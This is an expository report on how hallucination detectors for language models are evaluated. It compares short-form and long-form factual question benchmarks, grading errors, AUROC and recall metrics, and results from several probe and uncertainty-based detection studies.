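# Ceiling and floor effects in measuring hallucination detection on long-form and short-form factual questions

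## Factual questions, hallucination detectors and the scores they get

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes present false statements as fact. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, and also use the term for claims that have no support. A hallucination detector is any method that scores how likely a piece of a model's output is to be hallucinated. A reliable detector would let a chatbot mark doubtful passages or decline to answer, which matters most in fields such as medicine and law, where people already consult these systems.

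Researchers judge a detector by running it on a set of questions and comparing its scores with a record of which answers were wrong. Detectors do well when a question has one brief answer and noticeably worse when the answer runs to several paragraphs. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that one popular method scores 0.91 on trivia questions and 0.72 on long answers from the same model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hallucinations in long answers may well be harder to detect, but a test on long answers also uses different questions, different graders and a different unit of scoring, and any of these can change the score of the same detector.

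### From question to label

In every such test, someone chooses a question and a language model answers it. A grader, which may be a person, a program that counts shared words or another language model, labels the answer right or wrong. The detector scores the answer without access to that label. A metric then summarises how well scores and labels agree across the set. Because the metric relies on the grader's labels, if the grader marks a correct answer as wrong, a detector that properly gives it a low hallucination score loses credit.

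Short-form questions are fairly easy to grade. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that human annotators wrote so that each has exactly one answer. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the reference answer is Michio Sugeno. The annotators had to word questions to rule out other correct answers. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" is too broad because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm answer it, so the question has to specify "which city" or "which company".

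ChatGPT then compares each response with the reference and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect because half of it contradicts the reference, and a reply that tells the user to search the internet counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades. They estimate the benchmark's own error rate at around 3%, mostly from ambiguous questions and reputable sources that contradict each other.

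A long-form question looks as simple as a short-form one, but its answer contains many separate facts. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) prompted three systems with "Tell me a bio of" followed by a person's name. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 155 words and 35 facts, and the three systems' averages ranged from 26 to 41 facts. Because no reference answer exists for such a text, annotators split each biography into short statements, each containing one piece of information, and checked every statement against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography.

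A single right-or-wrong label would discard most of that work. Even among single sentences, 40% of ChatGPT's contained both supported and unsupported facts. Min and colleagues describe one biography with two thirds of its facts supported and another with a tenth. Both would score zero if only complete accuracy counted.

The term "long-form" can mislead here. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a prompt that asks for "a single brief but complete sentence". Both the prompt and the term come from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The 2025 study takes its questions from SimpleQA, TriviaQA (a 2017 collection of trivia questions) and two similar sets, all with reference answers, so each response still contains essentially one claim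 to check. In this report's terminology, these are short-form questions with wordier answers. The results help show how answering with a full sentence differs from answering with a bare name, but they should be applied to a 35-fact biography only with caution.

### How detectors produce a score

The detectors that need the least computation reuse probabilities the model already produces. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, and a low value suggests uncertainty. But the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the log-probabilities and exponentiating the negative of that average, which gives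 1.11 in both cases. Token entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, is calculated over all candidate tokens, not just the chosen one. It is near zero when one candidate has almost all the probability and high when many candidates share it. For a name or date several tokens long, Obeso and colleagues take the highest value of any token in it.

All of these measures mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. A model may split its probability between "Paris is France's capital" and "France's capital is Paris" without being uncertain which city is the capital. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy to fix this. The method samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups. A second, smaller language model checks whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question,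 and they go in the same group if they do. Suppose the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", ordinary entropy stays at 0.94, but the two Paris answers form one group with probability 0.9 and semantic entropy falls to 0.33.

Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that the model gives a different answer when asked again. The method is known to miss falsehoods that a model has learned and repeats every time, because the answers form a single group and the entropy is zero. It also takes more computation than reading off probabilities, because the model has to answer perhaps ten times. SelfCheckGPT, a related method, samples in the same way but checks whether the extra samples support or contradict the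 main response.

Probes use the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its next token. The linear probe that Obeso and colleagues trained multiplies the activations at one late layer by a set of learned weights, adds a constant and converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1 for each token. It adds almost no computing time, so it can run while the model is writing. Their stronger version also inserts LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights, into the earlier layers, which can change the model's behaviour. Both versions need access to the model's internals and labelled examples. Because the grader supplies the labels for both training and testing, it affects the probe at both stages.

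The remaining approach is to ask the model itself. Obeso and colleagues picked sentences from a model's answer and, in a follow-up turn, had the same model say yes or no to whether each contained a hallucination. Wei and colleagues asked models to give a percentage of confidence with each answer. Stated confidence rose with accuracy but was consistently too high. This overconfidence is a serious problem if a user takes the percentage at face value, but it matters much less in most detector tests, which check only whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones.

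*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 detectors on 17 datasets and groups the detectors by whether they use only the model's text, its probabilities or its internal states. Detectors that read internal states reached the highest scores, but no group was best everywhere, and the group averages differed little. On Llama-3.2-3B, one of the four main models, the averages were 0.659 for internal states, 0.665 for probabilities and 0.661 for text only.

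### What counts as one item

Published tests use three main units of text for detectors to score. Li and colleagues use the whole response, because they found smaller units hard to define consistently across tasks as different as trivia and computer code. Each response gets one label and one score, and they leave out responses in which the model declined to answer.

Min and colleagues score individual claims, which suits long answers much better. But extracting a claim usually means rewording it, and the reworded claim no longer lines up with the tokens the model produced. This makes claims hard to use for a probe that scores tokens as they appear. Obeso and colleagues therefore score entities (names, dates, places, quantities and citations), which have definite first and last tokens.

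Some errors can't be pinned to a single entity, because an answer can state a false relation between two real things. For example, it may give the wrong year for a real scientist joining a real academy, or the scientist may never have joined. The annotating model in their study sometimes marked a longer phrase for such errors, so the "entities" in the test include phrases as well as names. Their median length is five tokens, but some are much longer.

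Obeso and colleagues ran the same detectors on a short-form and a long-form test, so their study is useful for seeing how much changes between the two.

| Stage | Short-form test (TriviaQA) | Long-form test (LongFact) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A trivia question with a known answer | A prompt that asks for as many specific details as possible |
| Item | The one entity that answers the question | Every entity the annotating model extracts |
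| Grader | A language model with the reference answer in hand | Claude 4 Sonnet with web search and no reference answer |
| Selection | Only questions the model got right in all five tries or wrong in all five | All extracted entities that match the text word for word |
| Semantic entropy | Ten full answers to the question | Ten continuations from the point just before the entity |

The grader's labels also differ in meaning. On TriviaQA, an answer is labeled wrong if it doesn't match the reference. On LongFact, an entity is labeled hallucinated if the search contradicts it or if the annotating model finds too little information to verify or refute it, so some true but obscure details will be mislabeled as hallucinated. "Semantic entropy" also refers to somewhat different procedures in the two columns.

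### AUROC and recall at 10% false positives

Most studies summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong item gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a detector that scores every wrong item above every right one.

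Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four right answers the scores 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one makes 12 pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all four right ones, and the wrong answers at 0.7 and 0.4 each score higher than three. The wrong answer therefore has the higher score in 10 of the 12 pairs, or 0.83.

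AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example would leave it at 0.83, so uniformly inflated confidence does not affect it. For the same reason, AUROC does not help in choosing the warning threshold that a detector needs in use.

Recall at 10% false positives is the share of hallucinations a detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 10% of correct answers. With 100 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, the tester lowers the threshold until 10 correct answers score above it and are flagged. If 35 of the 50 wrong answers also score above it, recall is 0.70.

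Two detectors can have nearly the same AUROC but differ in recall at a low false positive rate. On LongFact answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, Obeso and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.706 for perplexity and 0.714 for semantic entropy. At a 10% false positive rate, perplexity caught 30% of the hallucinated entities and semantic entropy caught 39%. Semantic entropy evidently did better than perplexity among the highest-scored items, where a warning system would operate, and worse among lower-scored ones.

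A false-alarm rate of one in ten is also lenient for long text. ChatGPT's biographies in the data of Min and colleagues contain about 20 supported facts each, so a claim-level detector at this setting would wrongly flag about two facts per biography.

### Ceiling and floor effects

The terms "floor effect" and "ceiling effect" come from psychological and educational testing. If preschool children take an IQ test designed for adults, many will score near the lowest mark the test can report, and the results won't show how these children differ. This is a floor effect. An exam has a ceiling effect when it is so easy that most of the class gets nearly full marks, because the scores can't separate good students from outstanding ones.

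In hallucination detection, the floor is 0.5 rather than 0 because a detector can score 0.5 by guessing. The ceiling can arise in two separate ways, which need largely different remedies.

Faulty labels lower the highest score that any detector can reach. Suppose a perfect detector gives three wrong answers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and four right answers 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It ranks the wrong answer higher in all 12 pairs. If the grader mislabels the right answer at 0.2 as wrong, there are still 12 pairs, now from four answers labelled wrong and three labelled right. But the mislabelled answer ranks above only the 0.1 answer, and below those at 0.4 and 0.3. The perfect detector's score drops to 10 out of 12, the same score that the flawed detector earned above with correct labels, so nobody could tell from the scores alone whether the detector or the labels were at fault.

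Obeso and colleagues tested their long-form grader by planting 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia text. The grader found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities, and they write that such grading errors create a "performance ceiling". The height of this ceiling depends on both error rates. Harder questions would not raise it, and a better detector would be more likely to reach it.

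Easy tests produce a ceiling even when the labels are sound, because decent detectors all score close together near the top. On TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe of Obeso and colleagues scored 0.918 and semantic entropy scored 0.910. On LongFact the probe led by 0.13. The selection rule in the table probably contributes to this clustering, because it keeps only questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. The questions it removes, which the model got right only some of the time, are plausibly the hard ones to classify. The clustering was only partial, since the LoRA probe still scored 0.97. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the same five detectors ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, so whether a test is too easy for detectors depends on the model that answers as well as on the questions.

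Some papers, including the SimpleQA paper by Wei and colleagues and *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, also describe TriviaQA as "saturated", meaning that current models answer its questions too well for the set to separate one model from another. This ceiling on model accuracy does not imply a ceiling on detector scores. If a model gets 98 answers in 100 right, a detector has only two hallucinations to find, which makes its AUROC unstable but not necessarily high. To avoid saturation, Wei and colleagues kept a question in SimpleQA only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got it wrong. GPT-4o answered 38% of the finished set correctly in 2024, which leaves plenty of wrong answers for a detector to find, though they could be easy or hard to tell from the right ones.

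Scores near chance are even harder to interpret. If every detector in a comparison scores around 0.5, the detectors may have nothing useful to go on, or the labels may be worthless. Even a perfect detector would average 0.5 if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Li and colleagues report a similar case in summarisation, where the grader checks a summary against its source rather than against world knowledge, but the arithmetic is the same. On summaries from the model Qwen3-14B, 11 of the 17 detector variants scored below 0.55, but four detectors that use internal states reached 0.65 to 0.67. The labels must therefore carry some information, and the other detectors' low scores are at least partly due to the detectors themselves.

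## How much worse detectors score on long answers

Obeso and colleagues compared five detectors on two Llama models, using question sets including LongFact, HealthBench and TriviaQA. LongFact's questions call for detailed answers on many topics. HealthBench consists of medical prompts, which the researchers kept out of the probes' training data. Answers to both usually run to several paragraphs, while TriviaQA's questions need only short answers. The table gives the scores for Llama-3.3-70B, the larger model.

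| Detector | AUROC, LongFact | AUROC, HealthBench | AUROC, TriviaQA | Recall at 10% false positives, LongFact | Recall at 10% false positives, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

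Every detector scores lower on long answers. Semantic entropy's AUROC drops from 0.81 on short answers to 0.71 on LongFact, and the LoRA probe's drops from 0.98 to 0.90. Near the top of the AUROC scale, a small drop can mean a large relative increase in errors. The LoRA probe rates a right answer as more likely to be hallucinated than a wrong one in about 2 of every 100 pairs on TriviaQA and about 10 on LongFact. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct items, it misses 5% of the hallucinations on TriviaQA and 28% on LongFact.

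On Llama-3.1-8B, the uncertainty scores fall further. Token entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.74, while the linear probe falls from 0.92 to 0.85. Across both models, the probes drop by 0.06 to 0.08 from TriviaQA to LongFact, and the three uncertainty scores drop by 0.10 to 0.20. A shortage of long training examples probably doesn't explain the probes' drop, because about 22,000 of their 25,000 training samples were long answers.

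Scores drop most when the model is asked to check its own answers. Obeso and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 for this method on TriviaQA and 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. They had removed every sentence that mixed supported and hallucinated details, which should have made the long-form task easier. Fine-tuning the models for this task improved the scores only slightly.

### Where the scores bunch

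Four of the five detectors cluster near the top on the 8B model's TriviaQA answers, scoring between 0.90 and 0.94. At the low end, the three uncertainty scores for the 70B model lie within 0.01 of each other on LongFact and between 0.60 and 0.65 on HealthBench. Their recall on HealthBench is about 0.25, which is low but clearly above the 0.10 expected from guessing. The probes score 0.87 and 0.91 on the same HealthBench labels, so much higher scores are possible there.

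Scores also depend on the choice of questions. For the 70B model, semantic entropy scores 0.10 lower on LongFact than on TriviaQA, and another 0.11 lower on HealthBench, even though LongFact and HealthBench both have long answers. The choice of model matters about as much. Token entropy scores 0.94 on the 8B model's trivia answers and 0.84 on the 70B model's, although the researchers selected the trivia questions separately for each model, so the two sets differ.

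SimpleQA provides a further check because it pairs hard questions with short answers. Obeso and colleagues let a LoRA probe stop the 70B model whenever any token scored above 0.5. Without the probe, the model attempted 76% of the questions and got 28% of those right. With it, the model attempted 19% and got 50% of those right. These figures imply that the probe stopped about 83% of the wrong answers and about 55% of the right ones. On TriviaQA, a LoRA probe caught 95% of wrong answers while flagging only 10% of right ones. The comparison is rough because the SimpleQA probe was trained somewhat differently and could react to any token in the response, not just those in the answer. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that short answers can be hard to check too.

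### Training on one length and testing on the other

Short answers are much cheaper to label than long ones, so Obeso and colleagues asked whether a probe could learn from short answers alone. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, some only on TriviaQA and some only on LongFact, and tested each kind on both datasets. They varied the number of training examples and repeated each run with three random seeds.

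On TriviaQA, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained only on short ones. But on LongFact, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than those trained only on long ones at every training size.

It is fairly clear that probes for monitoring long answers should be trained on long answers. The reason is less clear, because the two training sets differ not only in length but also in the number of labelled entities per answer, the selection of questions and the grader, which uses web search only for LongFact. A probe trained on LongFact can therefore learn the biases of the grader used to test it, such as labelling unverifiable details as hallucinated, whereas a probe trained on TriviaQA cannot. Training a third probe on short questions about LongFact's topics, with labels from the same web search, would help separate the effect of length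 from these other differences.

The experiment also explains little of the overall gap in scores between short and long answers. The probes in the table were trained on both kinds and still scored lower on long ones. Perplexity and the two entropies are not trained on labelled answers, so a mismatch in training data cannot lower their scores, yet their scores drop more than the probes' do.

It is unlikely that much of the drop in the probes' scores on long answers comes from those answers containing more entities of a difficult type, such as dates. Obeso and colleagues found that the probes did about equally well on all the common types in LongFact++, their larger set of long-form prompts.

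### The disagreement over output probabilities

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach a harsher conclusion about uncertainty scores in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*. They had Llama-3-8B answer 200 LongFact prompts. As they describe it, the same model then split the answers into claims, wrote Google searches and judged the results. The searches supported 2,394 claims and contradicted 223.

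The researchers compared the 223 contradicted claims with 223 of the supported ones. For each claim, they calculated the average probability and average entropy of its tokens, plus versions that used only the least certain tokens. They concluded that none of these scores distinguished the two groups reliably better than random guessing. Using only the tokens in entities gave similar results. They argue that this is because the scores reflect the model's confidence in its wording of a claim rather than in the claim's correctness, and that different wordings of the same claim get different scores.

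Obeso and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.76 for perplexity and 0.74 for token entropy on LongFact answers from the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Both are well above chance, and the models are so similar that the difference between them is unlikely to explain the conflict.

Part of the conflict may come from how each team presents its evidence. Qin and colleagues base their conclusion on histograms of the scores, which can make a detector look useless even when it has some value. If the scores of right and wrong items follow bell curves of equal width, the two curves still overlap by about 60% of their area at an AUROC of 0.76. With 223 claims in each group, an AUROC would typically vary by about 0.03 by chance, so calculating one would probably have been enough to tell 0.6 from 0.5.

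The two studies also score different units. Obeso and colleagues score each entity separately, by its least certain token. In the entity-only version of the test by Qin and colleagues, a claim gets a single score even if it contains several entities. An unusual but correct surname could then make a true claim look doubtful, and the detector could miss a wrong date next to a familiar name.

The labels may also matter. Qin and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated only if the search results contradict it, while Obeso and colleagues also count details that the search results neither confirm nor contradict. Such details are often obscure, and a model is probably less certain when it writes them, so counting them as hallucinations may make uncertainty scores look somewhat better at detection.

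#### What probes find in the same kind of answers

Qin and colleagues state in their abstract that "internal states", by which they mean output probability and entropy, are not enough to detect hallucinations in long answers. This does not contradict the success of probes, which use the model's activations. The probe they trained reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on LongFact. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated claims that the detector flags and the share of factual claims that it passes, so guessing gives 50%.

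The 74.4% figure is not on the same scale as AUROC, but under the same assumption of equal bell curves, it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.82. This is close to the 0.85 that Obeso and colleagues report for their linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies' results are therefore roughly similar for probes and differ mainly for output probabilities.

Qin and colleagues got a better result, 76.1%, by fine-tuning the model to answer "True" or "False" to each claim. Their own method, RATE-FT, reached 79.6%. It adds an explanation to each training example and turns each claim into a question with the correct answer, so that the model practises answering as well as judging. Asking the model whether a claim was true, without fine-tuning, gave 69.9%. That result bears on the dispute over probabilities, because no method could beat chance by so much if the labels were mostly noise.

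They also split the results by answer length. The fine-tuned detector reached 74.4% on answers under 500 tokens, 77.2% on answers of 500 to 1,000 tokens and 75.1% on longer ones. RATE-FT showed the same slight rise and fall. So among answers that were already long, extra length did not steadily lower the score.

Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, also scored claims, but with a different procedure. They used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to rewrite each answer as short, self-contained claims. They then fed each claim on its own back into a language model and trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the activations at one token. The rewriting removes pronouns and gives the claims a standard form, so the probe is applied to tidier text than the original answer.

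Their probes were trained on LongFact and tested on biographies, which makes the task harder. AUROC rose from 0.73 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.76 for Llama-3.1-405B. The probes beat semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, and roughly matched methods that need many extra samples and up to 100 times as much computation. Their AUROC was still well below that of the entity probes.

The change of subject explains part of this gap. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe that Han and colleagues trained on LongFact claims scored about 0.80 on held-out LongFact claims and 0.75 on biographies. A probe trained on biographies scored 0.86 on held-out biographies and 0.71 on LongFact.

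Their results also show that a detector can appear to fail because of which token it reads. On validation data from the same model, a probe on the last token of each claim scored 0.80 and a probe on the first token scored 0.55. At the first token, the model has not yet read the rest of the claim, so its activations can hold little information about whether the claim is true.

| | Obeso and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
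|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Entity, in its original place | Claim extracted from the answer | Claim, rewritten and read by itself |
| Counted as hallucinated | Contradicted or unverifiable | Contradicted | Not supported |
| Model closest to 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Probability or entropy of tokens | AUROC 0.74 to 0.76 | No reliable gain over guessing | Not among the baselines |
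| Features for the probe | Activations at every token of the entity | Activations at the last token, or averages over tokens or layers | Activations at one token, usually the last |
| Test questions | LongFact, with LongFact in training | LongFact, with LongFact in training | Biographies, with LongFact in training |
| Probe result | AUROC 0.85 (linear) | Balanced accuracy 74.4% | AUROC 0.74 |

All three teams find that activations carry information about errors in long answers, but their results on output probabilities are harder to reconcile. In a fourth study, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) report AUROCs of 0.46 for perplexity and 0.51 for entropy on LongFact answers from Qwen2.5-7B. They use entity labels of the kind that Obeso and colleagues produced, so neither the unit nor the labelling rule easily explains these chance-level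 scores.

Their numbers should be treated with caution. Each of their two probes has the same AUROC and accuracy to four decimal places, 0.9022 for one probe and 0.9528 for the other. Two different measures would almost never match this closely twice, so at least one column is probably wrong. Their linear probe also scores 0.90, while Obeso and colleagues report 0.84 for a linear probe on the same model and prompts. A direct test would calculate perplexity per entity and per claim on the same set of answers. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that output probabilities are a weak and unreliable signal on long answers, with scores that depend heavily on how the tokens are chosen and combined.

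These comparisons mostly use open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025. The gap may be larger or smaller for newer models, which make fewer simple errors and perhaps more subtle ones.

### The same facts asked alone and together

None of the detector studies tests the same facts in both short and long answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) does, but it measures the accuracy of models, not of hallucination detectors. Its benchmark, SLAQ, covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half from the most viewed pages in their categories and half from the least viewed. Each topic has five short questions and one long question that asks for all five facts. Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered both versions. Gemini-2.5-Flash graded every answer against a reference, and its grades matched a human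 annotator's on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones.

Most models got 30% to 50% of the facts right in each format. All but the two smallest did better when each question came alone. For almost every model, 73% to 78% of the facts were either right in both formats or wrong in both.

A detector therefore has to find a different set of errors in each format. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 45 right when they are asked separately and 38 right when they are asked together, and the grade changes on 25 of them. Then 16 answers must have changed from right to wrong and 9 from wrong to right. Of the 62 errors in the long answers, 16 concern facts that the model gave correctly when asked directly. Those 16 errors alone could lower the detection score on the long answers, even if the detector did equally well on the errors that the two formats share.

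Even when a model answers a question wrongly in both formats, its two errors may differ. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues count any two wrong answers to the same question as a match. When the correct answer was "264 to 241 BCE", a model wrote "264 to 243 BCE" in one format and "264 to 241 AD" in the other. A detector might catch one of these errors and miss the other.

Some detectors have particular trouble with errors that appear only in long answers. The version of semantic entropy that Han and colleagues tested turns each claim into questions, asks the model those questions separately and measures how much the answers vary. If the model knows the fact and made a mistake only in the long text, its separate answers may all agree. The entropy is then close to zero, which makes the false claim look correct. Obeso and colleagues also use the name semantic entropy, but their version samples new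 continuations from just before the entity being checked and keeps the earlier text in place. The two versions could give opposite results on the same error.

Accuracy in SLAQ also falls with position, from 51% for the first fact the long question requests to 30% for the fifth. After four correct facts in a row, a model gets the next one right 57% of the time, compared with only 24% after three errors in a row. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues see this as momentum, in which errors lead to more errors. Familiarity with the topic could produce a similar pattern, since half the topics are obscure and a run of correct answers suggests that the topic is familiar to the model. The order of the questions may matter too, because someone writing questions from an article is likely to start with its most basic facts.

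They also examined which components of four small Qwen models produced each answer. When a model got a fact right in both formats, the components behind its short and long answers were more similar than when it got the fact right in only one. This could help explain why a probe trained on short answers loses accuracy on long ones. But when a model got a fact right in only one format, one of the two answers being compared was wrong, so the difference in similarity may be due more to errors than to answer length.

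### What changes along with length

When a study moves from short to long answers, at least four parts of the test change together:

- **The unit scored.** In a long answer the detector also has to score minor details that nobody asked about.
- **The prompt.** A request for as many specific details as possible pushes the model towards facts that it might otherwise have left out.
- **The base rate.** The TriviaQA test set is half right and half wrong by design. In long answers the share depends on the model, the questions and the grader. In the LongFact sample that Qin and colleagues used, 9% of the claims were hallucinated, while in the biographies that Han and colleagues collected from Llama-3.1-8B the share was 46%.
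- **The grader.** Without a reference answer, the grader usually has to search and judge what it finds, which introduces more label errors.

The raw drop in AUROC combines the effects of all four with any real loss in the detector's ability. SLAQ comes closest to separating them, because it keeps the facts, models and grader the same in both formats. Running the detectors on its paired answers, and reporting results separately for the facts the models got wrong in both formats, would give a much cleaner estimate of how much length itself lowers AUROC.

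## How long answers are graded and where the grading goes wrong

Short answers are simpler to grade because the grader can compare them with a reference answer. Their labels still contain errors, and the error rate is a baseline for judging the labels on long answers.

### One answer and one reference

Besides reading 300 graded responses, Wei and colleagues ran a larger check on SimpleQA. A third annotator answered 1,000 of its questions, and the automatic grader marked 944 of the answers correct and 56 incorrect. When the researchers read those 56, they found that the grader had wrongly failed 15, the annotator had made mistakes in 13, and the other 28 came from faults in the questions or references.

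The grader therefore failed only 1.5% of the answers by mistake, but those mistakes made up 27% of its "incorrect" labels because the annotator had made few real errors. The same thing can happen when a strong model answers easy questions. The researchers also assumed that the 944 passing answers were all correct.

Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous, such as one that asks for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. In other cases good sources disagree, as History.com and Wikipedia do on when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Some questions have two right answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a model that gives the year missing from the reference is wrongly labeled as hallucinating. Outdated reference answers should be rarer, because the annotators had to avoid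 questions whose answers change over time.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned SimpleQA and cut it to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They made most of the cuts to remove near-duplicates, balance the topics and respect web publishers' wishes. But when they compared sources for the 1,218 questions still left, they dropped 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. That share is four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues estimated.

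In several earlier rounds of filtering, Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. A question with a wrong reference answer is very likely to be one of those, so the 12% figure for faulty questions cannot be extended to SimpleQA as a whole. Any test set built from questions that models fail will tend to collect faulty reference answers, and SimpleQA itself was built using a milder version of the same rule.

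The original grader required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, so it marked a model wrong for answering that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018 when the reference was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues gave each numerical reference answer an acceptable range, typically 1% or 5% either side, but still required an exact match for small counts. On the same 1,073 questions, this change alone raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, from 56.5 to 58.4.

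The grade for a partly right answer depends heavily on the wording of the grading rules. For example, if a question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, the revised rules grade "Malia" as incorrect because it leaves out Sasha. If the model adds that it isn't sure about the other daughter, the answer counts as not attempted. Detector tests then treat the first answer as a hallucination and usually exclude the second, even though both give the same correct name.

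Haas and colleagues looked for responses that the grader handled inconsistently by grading each one ten times and reading those with the most varied grades. Typical cases were right answers with extra detail, numbers that were slightly off, claims that the information doesn't exist, and soft refusals. Their revised instructions tell the grader to judge only the part of the response that answers the question. A response that lists several candidate answers counts as an attempt only if it settles on one.

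Even when the grader has a reference answer, its labels can be unstable on some kinds of question. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) re-tested five methods for training models to be more factual and also examined the graders. When they replaced GPT-4o with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the grader, up to a third of the labels changed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On SimpleQA, no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.4 percentage points. SimpleQA's answers are names, dates and numbers, which probably leave the grader much less to interpret.

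### One sentence through the long-form procedure

Without a reference, the grader has to decide what the answer claims and find its own evidence. As an invented example, suppose a model's biography of the chemist Margaret Ellery includes this sentence: "Born in Leeds in 1931, she studied chemistry at Durham and wrote two popular textbooks." She was actually born in 1933, but the other three facts are true. The table shows the usual grading steps, with one realistic error at each.

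| Step | Correct result | Possible error | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split into claims | Four claims: birthplace, birth year, studies, textbooks | The grader adds a fifth claim, "She was born in Leeds in 1931" | One wrong year produces two false claims |
| Restore missing context | "She" becomes "Margaret Ellery" | "She" becomes "Ruth Hale", a colleague from the sentence before | True claims about Ellery become false claims about Hale |
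| Decide what can be checked | All four claims stay, without the word "popular" | The grader discards the textbooks as a matter of opinion | A true claim drops out of the test |
| Search for evidence | The search finds her obituary | The search finds nothing about her time at Durham | A true claim looks unsupported |
| Give a verdict | Only the birth year fails | The grader accepts 1931 from a page about another Margaret Ellery | A hallucination passes as true |
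| Combine | Three of four claims are right | The grader gives the whole sentence one label, "false" | Three true facts get the label of the false one |

Several of these errors appear in the results of Amatya and colleagues, who graded long answers with VeriScore, an automatic grader from 2024. When they ran it twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Two teams could therefore test the same detector on the same answers but score it on different claims. The grader also produced near-duplicates. From one biography, it extracted two claims that the subject was a community leader, differing only in a grammatical article, and counted both.

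Han and colleagues also name claim splitting as a possible source of inconsistency in their detector study. Most detectors that score claims depend on the same step, so the problem affects detection as well as grading.

Deciding what can be checked is hard, and graders can include too much or too little. VeriScore is meant to extract only verifiable claims, but two human annotators agreed that 24 of 300 sampled items were not claims. In one answer, it treated bare song titles as claims and marked them supported. VeriScore's developers report that SAFE, the grader published with LongFact, makes the opposite error because its relevance check removes many verifiable claims.

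Irrelevant claims raise a different problem, because they can be true. When Amatya and colleagues asked one model for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it responded that it had no information about him, then described garden designers in general. Such designers do consider climate and soil, so nearly every claim passed and the response scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. Claims like these give a detector true items that are probably easy to recognise.

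Filtering out claims judged irrelevant lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of general questions. But the filter was unreliable. When both annotators agreed on whether a removed claim was relevant, they confirmed the removal only 55% of the time.

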